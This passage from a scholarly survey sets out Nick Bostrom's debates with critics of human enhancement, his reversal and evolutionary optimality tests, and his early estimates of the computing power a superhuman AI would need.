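In his 2003 paper on genetic enhancement, Bostrom uses height as an example of a positional good, one that is valuable only because it gives its owner an advantage over others. Tall men in Western societies earn more on average and people find them more attractive, so parents might sensibly pay for two extra inches. If every family did so, nobody would be better off and the money would be wasted. Health is a non-positional good because a healthy person benefits however healthy other people are. Other people benefit too, since they are less likely to catch a disease.

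Intelligence is partly a positional good, meaning that some of its benefit comes from having more of it than other people. A cleverer applicant may take a job that someone else would have got. But most people would also like to understand more for its own sake, and others benefit from a clever person's conversation and the taxes that person pays. Bostrom would encourage and perhaps subsidise enhancements whose overall effect on other people is good, and discourage purely positional ones, for instance with a progressive tax on consumption. He admits that these effects are difficult even to estimate.

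Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if enhancements keep improving, each generation will have better ones than the last, and people might be obsolete by their early twenties. He calls this an "enhanced rat race", and argues that it may be rational to prefer that many such enhancements never become available. This is a good answer to Bostrom's comparison of height and health, which considers only a single moment, because an enhancement can be worth having when parents buy it and still leave the child behind twenty years later. The argument doesn't apply to enhancements that mostly prevent disease, since a person whose enhanced immune system is ten years out of date still gets fewer infections than someone with no enhancement.

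Bostrom also thought that genetic medicine might reduce inequality at first. Scientists understood some single-gene diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, much better than the many genes that influence intelligence, so people with the worst genetic disadvantages might benefit first.

### Kass on repugnance and human nature

Kass wrote about cloning, but his argument applies to enhancement in general. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) expanded his testimony to a national commission and a 1997 article in *The New Republic*. He asked whether anyone can give a fully adequate argument against incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or against eating human flesh. He thought that people cannot, and that nobody considers their revulsion suspect for that reason. He concluded that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot put into arguments. The economist Bryan Caplan, who also thinks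 moral theory should begin with concrete cases, called the essay an "instant classic" on Econlib (2009).

A contributor to Commonweal notes Kass's admission that repugnance is "not an argument". But *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) quotes him putting the whole burden of argument on those who dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. Kass also appealed to repugnance against in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and that example counts against him. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they had begun life in a test tube, and that this proved entirely false. Haldane had expected every new biological invention to provoke such disgust, and had expected the disgust to pass. Disgust at incest has been much more lasting. Repugnance alone can't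 show which kind of case a new one resembles, so people have to examine the reasons for it.

Kass's second argument is that each species has been given its own nature, and that turning a man into something more than a man might dehumanise him just as turning him into a cockroach would. Bostrom replies that some of what nature gives us is harmful, including cancer, malaria, dementia and the human capacity for rape and genocide. This fully answers anyone who treats what is natural as a guide to what is good.

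Kass's better argument was a prediction that once people could master their own nature, they would make themselves placid and shallow, and "Promethean man will become a contented cow". He cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens live in drugged contentment. Bostrom replies that these citizens are in many ways less capable than present-day humans, and so are hardly posthuman. He finds no support for Kass's claim that such an outcome is inevitable, and proposes to prevent it by defending individual freedom of choice against any would-be world controllers.

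That remedy does not cover a danger Bostrom had described two years earlier. In the paper on genetic enhancement, he warned that people might alter their children's drives so that the children grew up content with shallow lives and passed the same values on, leaving humanity stuck. Loving parents could bring this about one family at a time, without a dictator, because an easily contented child is an attractive prospect. Bostrom advised beginning with enhancements that open more possibilities than they close, such as better memory. This is sensible, but it requires parents to use their freedom wisely, and Kass mainly feared that they would not.

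### Fukuyama, Annas and equal moral status

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama used "Factor X" to mean the essential human quality that remains when everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, class and talent, is stripped away, and that entitles everyone to equal respect. Bostrom calls it mysterious, though Fukuyama did try to explain it as a whole that combines reason, moral choice and emotion and can't be reduced to any one of them. He feared that if engineers alter parts of this whole, some people may lose the basis of their claim to equal treatment. When *Foreign Policy* asked several writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama chose transhumanism and suggested that equality might be its first victim. Sorgner's chapter *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* takes its title from that phrase.

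Bostrom answers by separating two meanings of "dignity": moral status, which is the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, and a quality of excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both. He accuses Fukuyama of assuming that a society has a fixed amount of moral recognition to share out. Western societies extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people, and nobody else lost theirs. Bostrom also sees no reason why posthumans could not be nobler than humans. In his history of transhumanism, he finds a precedent in Pico della Mirandola's oration of 1486, quoting its idea that man is free to shape himself and may sink to the level of the brutes or rise towards the divine.

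The distinction shows that someone can be far more excellent than another person and have exactly the same rights, but it only half answers Fukuyama's main worry. Reformers who demanded votes for women argued that women were as capable as men, but posthumans would by definition be far more capable than humans. If moral status depends on capacities, posthumans might claim more of it. One answer, which the philosopher Allen Buchanan defended in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), is that moral status has a threshold, and everyone who passes it has full status however far beyond it they go. Bostrom says that dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on its origin. But he sets aside borderline cases, such as fetuses and patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, for separate treatment. This is a significant gap because Fukuyama worried most about the weakest.

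George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared violence more than a loss of status. In 2002 they proposed an international treaty that would treat cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. They argued that posthumans might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first. Bostrom replies that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws stop them from enslaving one another. The tallest nine-tenths of the population do not kill the shortest tenth, although in principle they could. He also expects a continuum of modified and unmodified people instead of two species.

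This is convincing for moderate enhancements but weaker for extreme ones, because laws restrain strong people partly through the combined strength of everybody else. Bostrom accepts this limit. He writes that if one being or a small group could take over the planet, whoever created it would be obliged to make sure that it had humane inclinations. He gives superintelligent machines as the example and adds that the case was not imminent.

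### Habermas and Sandel on the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a subtler objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He argued that a person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life to be free. Ordinarily, nobody chooses the body a child is born with, and her parents shape her by talking to her, so she can later argue back. A child whose parents selected her genes finds their intentions built into her body, and she cannot argue back in the same way. In his view, she and her parents are then no longer equals in the way that free people ought to be.

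Bostrom replies that nobody chooses her own genes, so the child has as much choice as she would if her genes had been left to chance. She may have more, because health, intelligence and self-control open up more ways to live. Hans Jonas had a similar worry and wrote of the living being in bondage to the dead. Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology and can reverse whatever they dislike. He also imagines that playing Mozart to pregnant women improved their children's musical talent. He argues that nobody would ban the practice for fear that a violinist might be upset to learn that her parents had "programmed" her.

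These replies show that the child need not have fewer options, but Habermas objected to her relationship to the people who chose for her. A person can have plenty of options and still be living out somebody else's plan. The promise of reversal also suits a population better than an individual, since a woman of thirty cannot have a different childhood. The history of IVF helps Bostrom less here than it does against Kass, because doctors used IVF to create children, not to design them. The Mozart example is stronger, because parents already do a great deal to shape children who cannot answer back, and Habermas has to explain why genes are so different from early music lessons. Bostrom suspected that critics were applying a double standard, and he soon helped devise a "reversal test", in which people who oppose raising a trait consider whether lowering it would be better.

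Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard and another member of Kass's council, objected to the wish for mastery itself. In *The Case against Perfection*, published as an article in 2004 and later as a book, he argued that people should see their talents as gifts because they did nothing to deserve them. He thought this view makes successful people humbler and more willing to help the unlucky. Parents who choose their children's traits, he argued, lose "openness to the unbidden", the readiness to love a child whose traits they did not choose. He located the harm mainly in the parents' character and in social solidarity, so his objection would still apply if a designed child were perfectly healthy and happy.

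In the 2008 paper, Bostrom says only that he is making no claim about what a desire to become posthuman expresses. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Sandel's objection. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child who, thanks to enhancement, was "bright, beautiful, healthy, and happy". This is a clear example of what Sandel objects to, love that depends on the child's qualities. But Sandel must explain why parents who vaccinate a child or pay for a tutor do not show the same fault. He answers that medicine restores natural capacities while enhancement overrides them. His case therefore depends on a clear line between treatment and enhancement, and vaccines make that line hard to draw because they give people an immunity they never had.

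### Whether the same person would survive

Even if a posthuman life is excellent, a human may not be able to have one. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. If a scientist gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs would probably no longer exist, so he would not benefit from the better life.

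Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman and still be the same person if she gained new capacities slowly and by her own choice, while keeping her memories, many of her basic desires and her relationships. The easiest case is a longer healthy life. Someone who learned that a doctor would switch off her ageing overnight might worry that the procedure would fail, but she would have no reason to fear that its success would kill her. Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans do not reach that far. Bostrom replies that by the same reasoning it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being toddlers and toddlers make no plans for middle age.

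Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. On a lenient view of identity, a baby survives the change into an adult, so a human could survive an equally large change into a posthuman. On a strict view neither survives, but nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up, so losing identity in this sense cannot be what matters.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement but argues that radical enhancement threatens people's identities and the experiences and relationships they value as human beings. The comparison with childhood leaves him room to object, because a baby has hardly any projects or friendships to lose, while a woman of forty may have built her life around them. Bostrom thinks the case that she would survive becoming posthuman is strongest if she keeps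 many of them, though he doesn't insist on it. But if her mind grows far beyond her husband's and her friends', she may remember why she loved them and still have little to say to them. Making the change slowly doesn't prevent this, because many small steps can add up to a large loss.

Bostrom allows that a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to change might be worse off as a posthuman. He treats this as a special case, but many people have commitments to others who would stay as they are. His claim that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people still holds, because whole families and groups of friends might change together, though it is much less useful to someone who has to decide alone.

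### Purpose in a solved world

The morality adviser in the dragon fable complains that people who want to live longer ignore "the higher questions about what life is to be used for". Bostrom meant readers to laugh at him, but later wrote a long book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), on the adviser's question. The book assumes that technology is mature and that people have solved their main political problems, and much of it is written as a week of lectures by a fictional Professor Bostrom.

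At first machines would take over paid work, and people could spend their time on hobbies, learning, exercise and their children. Bostrom then imagines technology that makes these activities unnecessary too. A drug could keep people fit without exercise, and a device could put knowledge into the brain without study. A machine might even look after children better than their parents could. He calls this condition "deep redundancy". People in it would resemble the "autopotent" system he described to the Extropians in 1997, which could switch on its own pleasure and had no reason to work for it.

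In 2008, Bostrom replied to the worry about boredom by saying that posthumans could take on harder challenges. That answer no longer works if machines can meet those challenges too. In *Deep Utopia* he notes that pleasure, at least, would be easy to supply, and that people could still enjoy beauty and understanding. He looks partly to games for purpose. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole herself, using a club, and no machine can do that for her. He also thinks other people would give rise to some purposes that machines could not fulfill, as when a friend wants a particular person's company or a tradition requires human participants.

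It is doubtful that a purpose people adopt just to have one can matter as much as feeding a hungry child, and Bostrom acknowledges that something would be lost. He suggests that much of the value people now find in struggle comes from problems they would be glad to be rid of. He makes the same argument in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", but here he is less certain about what life would be like after the problems were solved.

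The dignity objection has returned in discussions of AI. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They warned that comparing people too closely with machines can encourage a habit of valuing people for the work they can do. They wrote that a person's worth depends on having been created in the image of God, not on skills or cognitive achievements, and that an unconscious patient has it in full.

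An earlier Vatican declaration, *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), distinguishes the dignity that everyone has simply by existing from the moral dignity that people can lose by behaving badly. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between status and quality. Catholics and transhumanists can agree that a cleverer being does not have greater rights, but they disagree about where rights come from. The Vatican's answer protects the patients whom Bostrom set aside, but it depends on accepting the Vatican's theology. It would presumably also cover a genetically enhanced child, who is still a human being. It would not cover a mind running on a computer, which would have dignity on Bostrom's account.

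## Status quo bias and the wisdom of nature: two tests for enhancement

Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, devised the reversal test to check whether critics of enhancement were applying a double standard. *The Reversal Test* (2006) argues that much of the opposition comes from status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Three years later, Bostrom and Sandberg published a different test. They took seriously the worry that tampering with an evolved body may do more harm than good.

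### Evidence of the bias

Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance if doctors could raise human intelligence safely and cheaply. Nobody can calculate the answer, because nobody can predict all the consequences or be sure how to value them. People have to rely partly on intuition, so removing a bias may improve their judgement more than gathering further facts would.

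Bostrom and Ord cite several experiments. In one, students who filled in a questionnaire were given either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar at random, and could then swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". About half should have received the reward they liked less, but roughly 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have become fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake.

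Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a 1991 survey of electricity customers in California. Some had a much more reliable supply than others, and each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred the combination they already had, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with an unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable one. Some households may have had good reasons to keep what they had, such as having already bought a generator. But William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in 1988 when they asked people how they would invest an imaginary inheritance. An investment was much more popular when people were told that much of the money was already in it, although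 switching cost almost nothing.

One cause of the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. When the programmes were described as saving 200 people for certain or having a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so someone who overweights the losses will reject some changes that would do more good than harm.

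These experiments make it likely that status quo bias affects some judgements about enhancement. They can't show which ones, and an opponent could just as well accuse Bostrom and Ord of a bias towards novelty. Bostrom and Ord use the reversal test to distinguish judgements that reflect status quo bias from those that don't.

### The reversal test

The test applies to any trait that varies by degrees, and has four steps:

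1. Someone judges that changing a trait in one direction would have bad overall consequences.
2. That person considers changing the same trait in the opposite direction.
3. If this also seems bad, the person has to explain why no change to the trait could improve matters.
4. If the person can't explain it, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The third step rests on a mathematical argument. Let G(x) be how good the consequences are when the trait has the value x. A critic who rejects both an increase and a decrease of a small amount d is claiming that G(x) is greater than both G(x + d) and G(x − d). This means the present value is a local optimum, the top of a hill on the graph. Most points on a curve are on a slope, where a small enough step in one direction leads upwards. It would be a coincidence if the present value were at the top, so anyone who believes it is should have a reason.

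The test exposes some weak arguments against enhancing intelligence. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that a general rise in intelligence would benefit anyone, since being clever gives people status only while others are less clever. Kean Birch argued that if all parents chose more intelligent children, none of the children would be better off. But if intelligence mattered only by comparison, lowering everyone's by the same amount would also be harmless. Hardly anyone would be indifferent to a chemical that did this to every child in a country. Holm and Birch therefore need another reason to think a general increase would be worthless.

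Bostrom and Ord thought that *Beyond Therapy*, the 2003 report of Kass's council, came close to applying the reversal test. The council's members worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether, if so, lifespans had already increased too far. They wrote that they would not want to shorten present lifespans, but didn't pursue the question further. Since they didn't claim that the present lifespan was ideal, they needed to explain why lengthening and shortening it would both be unwelcome.

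Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. Sandel probably does, because he thinks parents already have too much control over their children and would welcome a reduction. When someone objects that only the rich would be able to buy intelligence, Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. They concede that this reply doesn't work for people of average welfare, whose intelligence is at a local optimum for equality because raising or lowering it would make society less equal.

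The final step is also weaker than it looks. Bostrom and Ord infer that if people change their minds after taking the test, bias must have affected their earlier judgement, but they might have changed their minds because the point about local optima was new to them. People who fail to give a reason may also have one they can't put into words, as Kass claimed about repugnance. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, similarly suggests that the bias itself may have some adaptive value. That is possible, but it doesn't help us decide when to trust the feeling.

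### Four ways to answer it

Bostrom and Ord describe four arguments that could justify keeping a trait as it is. They accept that each sometimes succeeds, but think all four fail for intelligence.

One reason to think that a human trait is already close to its best value is evolutionary adaptation. If hearts had been too small for human bodies, natural selection would probably have enlarged them, so the average heart is probably about the right size for the body. This reasoning works only if the trait does the same job now as it did in prehistory, its costs and benefits have not changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people to reproduce also makes their lives go well. Bostrom and Ord argue that intelligence does not meet these conditions. Modern life, for example, demands reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material.

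A critic can also appeal to transition costs. For example, the metric system is better than American measures, but the United States might be right not to switch. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so Bostrom and Ord accept that it may be best not to change average height. A cleverer population would need new school curricula and perhaps harder games. But these changes would be needed only once, while the benefits would last, and schools already rewrite their curricula for much less important reasons.

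The argument from risk is harder to answer. Even if the present level of intelligence isn't the best one, a change might go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that people find losses easier to imagine. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as medicine, poetry and humour, or harms such as nuclear weapons. The example is persuasive partly because the reader belongs to the species that benefited. Bostrom and Ord add that cleverer people could protect themselves better against pandemics and against dangers nobody has yet noticed. This is true, but they also list better weapons among the critics' worries, and they don't estimate which effect would be larger.

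Some philosophers hold the person-affecting view that we should benefit people who exist now or will exist regardless of our choices, but have no general duty to create new people with better lives. On this view, parents have no direct reason to choose an embryo because it would become a more intelligent person. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people would still gain from a more capable younger generation, which could look after them in old age and cure more diseases. The view hardly counts against adults improving their own minds. Nobody thinks adults should make themselves slightly less intelligent, for example by eating lead paint, so anyone who also opposes a slight increase has to explain why the present level is ideal.

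### The double reversal test

Because people would weigh transition costs and risks by intuition, status quo bias could affect those judgements as well. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a longer test, which they introduce with a story:

1. A poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water.
2. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. People take it, and average intelligence stays the same.
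3. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.
4. They could prevent this by putting poison back into the water or by having brain surgery.

Nearly everyone would take the therapy at the second step and refuse the poison at the fourth. A society that does both ends up where it would have been if its water had never been poisoned and it had taken the therapy as an enhancement. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for taking the therapy even if the water is never poisoned.

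The story separates two meanings of "status quo" that usually go together, the present level of intelligence and what will happen if people do nothing. At the second step, people act to keep intelligence at its present level, while at the fourth they do nothing and it rises. Anyone who judges that they should let it rise has already taken into account new curricula, unknown dangers and the effects on existing people, so a critic can't raise these again as separate objections.

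Bostrom and Ord admit that the two cases may differ morally, since poisoning people is different from failing to improve them, but they see no important difference in the consequences. They also consider the objection that a deliberate enhancement would set a precedent for further ones. In reply, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. They challenge the critic to say at which point someone should have withheld the therapy or kept the poison.

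In the fourth step, people's refusal to interfere can't prove by itself that the rise in intelligence would be good, because people biased in favour of whatever happens by default would refuse even if the rise were going to be harmful. The means of reversal matter too. When Bostrom and Ord apply the test to height, the remedy is growth hormone, and they think people might reasonably stop taking it once the threat to height had passed. In the intelligence example, the only ways to reverse the rise are poison and brain surgery. A fairer test would offer a harmless pill that undoes the therapy. Most people would probably refuse that as well, and their refusal would be better evidence that they value the extra intelligence and are not just horrified by the poison.

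### Cohen's defence of what already exists

Bostrom and Ord assume that if a change would make things better overall, the only reasons to keep the old state of affairs are the burdens and risks of changing it. G. A. Cohen, a left-wing philosopher known for his work on Marx and equality, rejected this assumption. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argued that people should value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains. He also argued that a thing can matter because of its relation to a particular person, and that people should accept some things as given.

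*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use its unique material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would let him, but most people would want to keep *David*. Cohen applied the same thought to human beings, writing that he would not want genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad traits, such as envy, because they are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish.

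This would explain why a person might reject both an increase and a decrease in intelligence without believing that the present level is best. Either change might destroy something valuable that already exists. Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord were discussing judgements about consequences, while his view was about how people should treat valuable things.

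Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, disagrees with Cohen on that point but partly defends his principle. Nebel argues that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. Suppose a man could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. One death is normally better than two, but this outcome may be worse because he killed his mother. Similarly, if people ought to preserve valuable things, a world where they do is better in that respect. Cohen's principle therefore does bear on consequences, and critics of enhancement can use it to answer the reversal test.

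Nebel also defines status quo bias differently, as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the tendency is irrational. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or accidents. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British drive on the left now, since that is only a convention. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has good reason to wish that the original children had lived, however good the new ones are, because children are valuable in themselves. On Nebel's account, Cohen's conservatism is a status quo bias that is sometimes rational.

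How much Cohen's principle helps critics of cognitive enhancement depends on what the enhancement would destroy. Nebel suggests it could destroy existing ways of life and a culture's understanding of itself, but he calls the principle's help only "partial" because the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more. He also warns that people may use the principle as an excuse, especially where the status quo is unjust. The poison story is another reason to think the principle carries little weight here. When the poison disappears, rising intelligence threatens the existing way of life just as an enhancement would, yet few people would want to stop the rise, even with a harmless pill.

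Pugh and colleagues raise a different problem. Carving *Eve* destroys *David*, but a woman who improves her memory still exists afterwards. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly as it was. Installing electricity did not harm that identity, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad might. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's principle counts mainly against sudden and radical changes, and that it may support drugs that slow ageing, because these preserve existing people. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the principle, so he would have had to accept any enhancement that justice required.

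Other writers doubt that conservatism about value is needed to explain the cases. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a consequentialist can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. *David* would then be worth more than a newly carved *Eve*, however beautiful. A blog post, *Against Conservatism About Value*, treats Cohen's principle as status quo bias presented as a theory. This is a reason to be suspicious of the intuitions behind the principle, but it doesn't refute them. Parents prefer their own children to better-behaved replacements, and the finding that people are reluctant to give up mugs doesn't show that the parents are making the same mistake.

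### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Evolution was one of the four possible answers to the reversal test, and Bostrom and Sandberg later based a separate test on it in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They begin by agreeing with the critics that evolved systems are complicated and poorly understood, and that attempts to improve them often backfire. They argue that the belief that "nature knows best" contains some truth, and try to separate that truth from the vaguer feeling that changing human nature is wrong.

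Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if a proposed change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. If no one can answer it, there is a presumption against the change (see *Evolution heuristic*). There are three kinds of answer.

The answer may be that the trade-offs have changed. A larger brain may bring greater intelligence, but it also needs more energy. For people who often went hungry, the need for extra food could have outweighed the benefit of extra intelligence. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Bostrom and Ord had already pointed out that food is now plentiful in rich countries and that doctors can perform caesarean sections. If these problems kept brains from growing larger, they are now much weaker reasons to keep brains at their current size. But a larger brain might have other drawbacks that nobody has identified,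 and it would be easy to make up a story about prehistoric hunger to justify almost any drug. The answer is convincing only if there is evidence that the old drawback was real, that it limited the trait, and that it has diminished.

A different answer is that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, which are not always the traits people value. People who could become infertile at will would usually leave fewer descendants, so it is no surprise that humans did not evolve this ability. Contraception provides it, and many people want it because it lets them choose when to have children. Bostrom and Ord also suggest that a capacity for cruelty and cheating may have helped some ancestors to reproduce. This would explain why evolution did not remove it, though a drug that reduced cruelty might also reduce people's willingness to defend themselves.

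The remaining possibility is that evolution could not produce the change. Evolution works in small steps, and each step usually has to be at least harmless to the animals that carry it. In the human eye, nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no blind spot because its fibres lie behind the cells. Turning one design into the other would take many coordinated changes, and the eyes in between would probably see worse. A genetic engineer could in principle plan the whole change in advance. That answers the challenge, but it doesn't make the change any easier to engineer, and people get by very well with a blind spot.

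*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the updated version of the chapter, uses the same concern to help explain the intuition that treating disease is acceptable while enhancement is suspect. A doctor who treats an infection is usually trying to restore a body to a state that evolution has already tested, while someone who enhances a healthy body has no such guide. This is a practical reason for more caution about enhancement, but it does not make enhancement wrong.

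### Where the burden falls

The two tests seem to put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under the reversal test, critics of enhancement have to explain why the present level of a trait is best, while under the evolutionary challenge, supporters have to explain why evolution left it there. In practice the tests are compatible, because natural selection is one of the few things that could have put a trait at a local optimum without anyone planning it. If supporters can show that selection operated under different conditions, favored different outcomes from the ones we want, or could not reach the improvement, critics lose that explanation and have to rely on the drawbacks or risks of the change, or the value of what already exists. If supporters can't show any of these, critics have a good reason for leaving the trait alone, and accusing them of bias would be unfair.

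A proposal that does well on both tests may still be a bad idea. Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is medically safe, which only human trials could establish. They also leave out objections that don't depend on consequences, including most objections about dignity.

The reversal test is also weaker for larger changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. If the best average IQ were 110, raising the average from 100 to 105 would be an improvement, but raising it to 160 and lowering it to 40 might both be disasters. Someone could therefore reject both extremes without believing that 100 was ideal. Similarly, someone could accept the case for slightly better memories and still object to becoming posthuman. Bostrom and Ord could answer by repeating the test after each small improvement, but then people would have to judge each step when they reached it and might find good reason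 to stop.

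## Superintelligence in the early papers, 1997 to 2004

Bostrom wrote a paper on superhuman AI before he wrote most of his papers on human enhancement. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined the case for believing that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He had already used the same figures in a version dated 10 December 1997, while he was at the London School of Economics (Bostrom, 1997). He thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg, all regulars on the Extropians' list, for their suggestions.

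Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covered wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. A superintelligence could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they do many things worse than a single person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

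### How much computing a brain needs

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power from four numbers:

- about 10¹¹ neurons
- about 5 × 10³ synapses (connections) for each neuron
- about 10² signals a second along each synapse
- about 5 bits of information in each signal

Multiplying these figures gives 10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷. He counted each bit as one operation without arguing for this assumption. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

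The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure by a different method. He estimated the computing power of the human retina from what a robot needs to detect edges in an image, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. This gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina was more wasteful than the rest of the brain. But to match a brain at the lower figure, a machine would need efficient programs to replace groups of 1,000 neurons. Bostrom conceded that engineers might learn to write such programs only after they had built a complete artificial brain.

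The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom considered two versions of "Moore's law", with speeds doubling every 12 months or every 18 months. The table gives his dates for both rates, the dates his assumptions imply, and the dates when the fastest supercomputer reached each speed.

| Operations a second | Bostrom's dates | Recalculated dates | Reached |
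|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's estimate) | 2004 or 2008 | 2004 or 2007 | By October 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's estimate, rounded) | 2015 or 2024 | 2014 or 2022 | 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (the same, unrounded) | None given | 2015 or 2024 | 2020 |

Bostrom evidently calculated his later dates from the unrounded figure. He also extrapolated past about 2012, although he wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power after that. The hardware still arrived within the periods he gave.

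Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In 2000 he reported that IBM was planning a machine called Blue Gene, which would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. In October 2005 he added that the fastest version, Blue Gene/L, had reached about a quarter of that speed, enough to pass Moravec's estimate. In the same postscript he described Blue Brain, a project to simulate 10,000 neurons in much greater detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10¹² operations a second. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Using his own count of 10¹¹ neurons gives a figure ten times higher.

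In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had outlined the case for superintelligence without meaning to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

AI companies now have far more computing power than Bostrom thought a brain required. A single AI training chip can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and the largest clusters contain more than a hundred thousand such chips. A cluster of that size can perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, or 400 times his unrounded estimate. But when a supercomputer passed Moravec's figure in 2005, no machine became as intelligent as a person. Either Moravec's figure was too low or researchers did not know how to write the software.

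### Where the software would come from

Bostrom doubted that programmers could type in everything a mind needs to know, as the builders of CYC, an encyclopaedic system, had been trying to do for more than a decade. He preferred a machine that learned as a child does. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply its experience, and that only the brain's learning rules and a suitable initial structure were missing. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about both by 2012.

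The guess would be far too optimistic if each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, but Bostrom gave evidence against this. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Humans also outstripped other animals over a fairly brief period, so evolution had little time to build detailed knowledge into the brain.

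Whales and dolphins are a possible counterexample, because they have much larger cortices than humans but lack human-level language. Bostrom replied that the difference might be simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He may be right, but even a simple difference can be hard to find. His evidence showed that the brain learns a great deal for itself, which made his approach more promising but gave him little basis for predicting when it would succeed.

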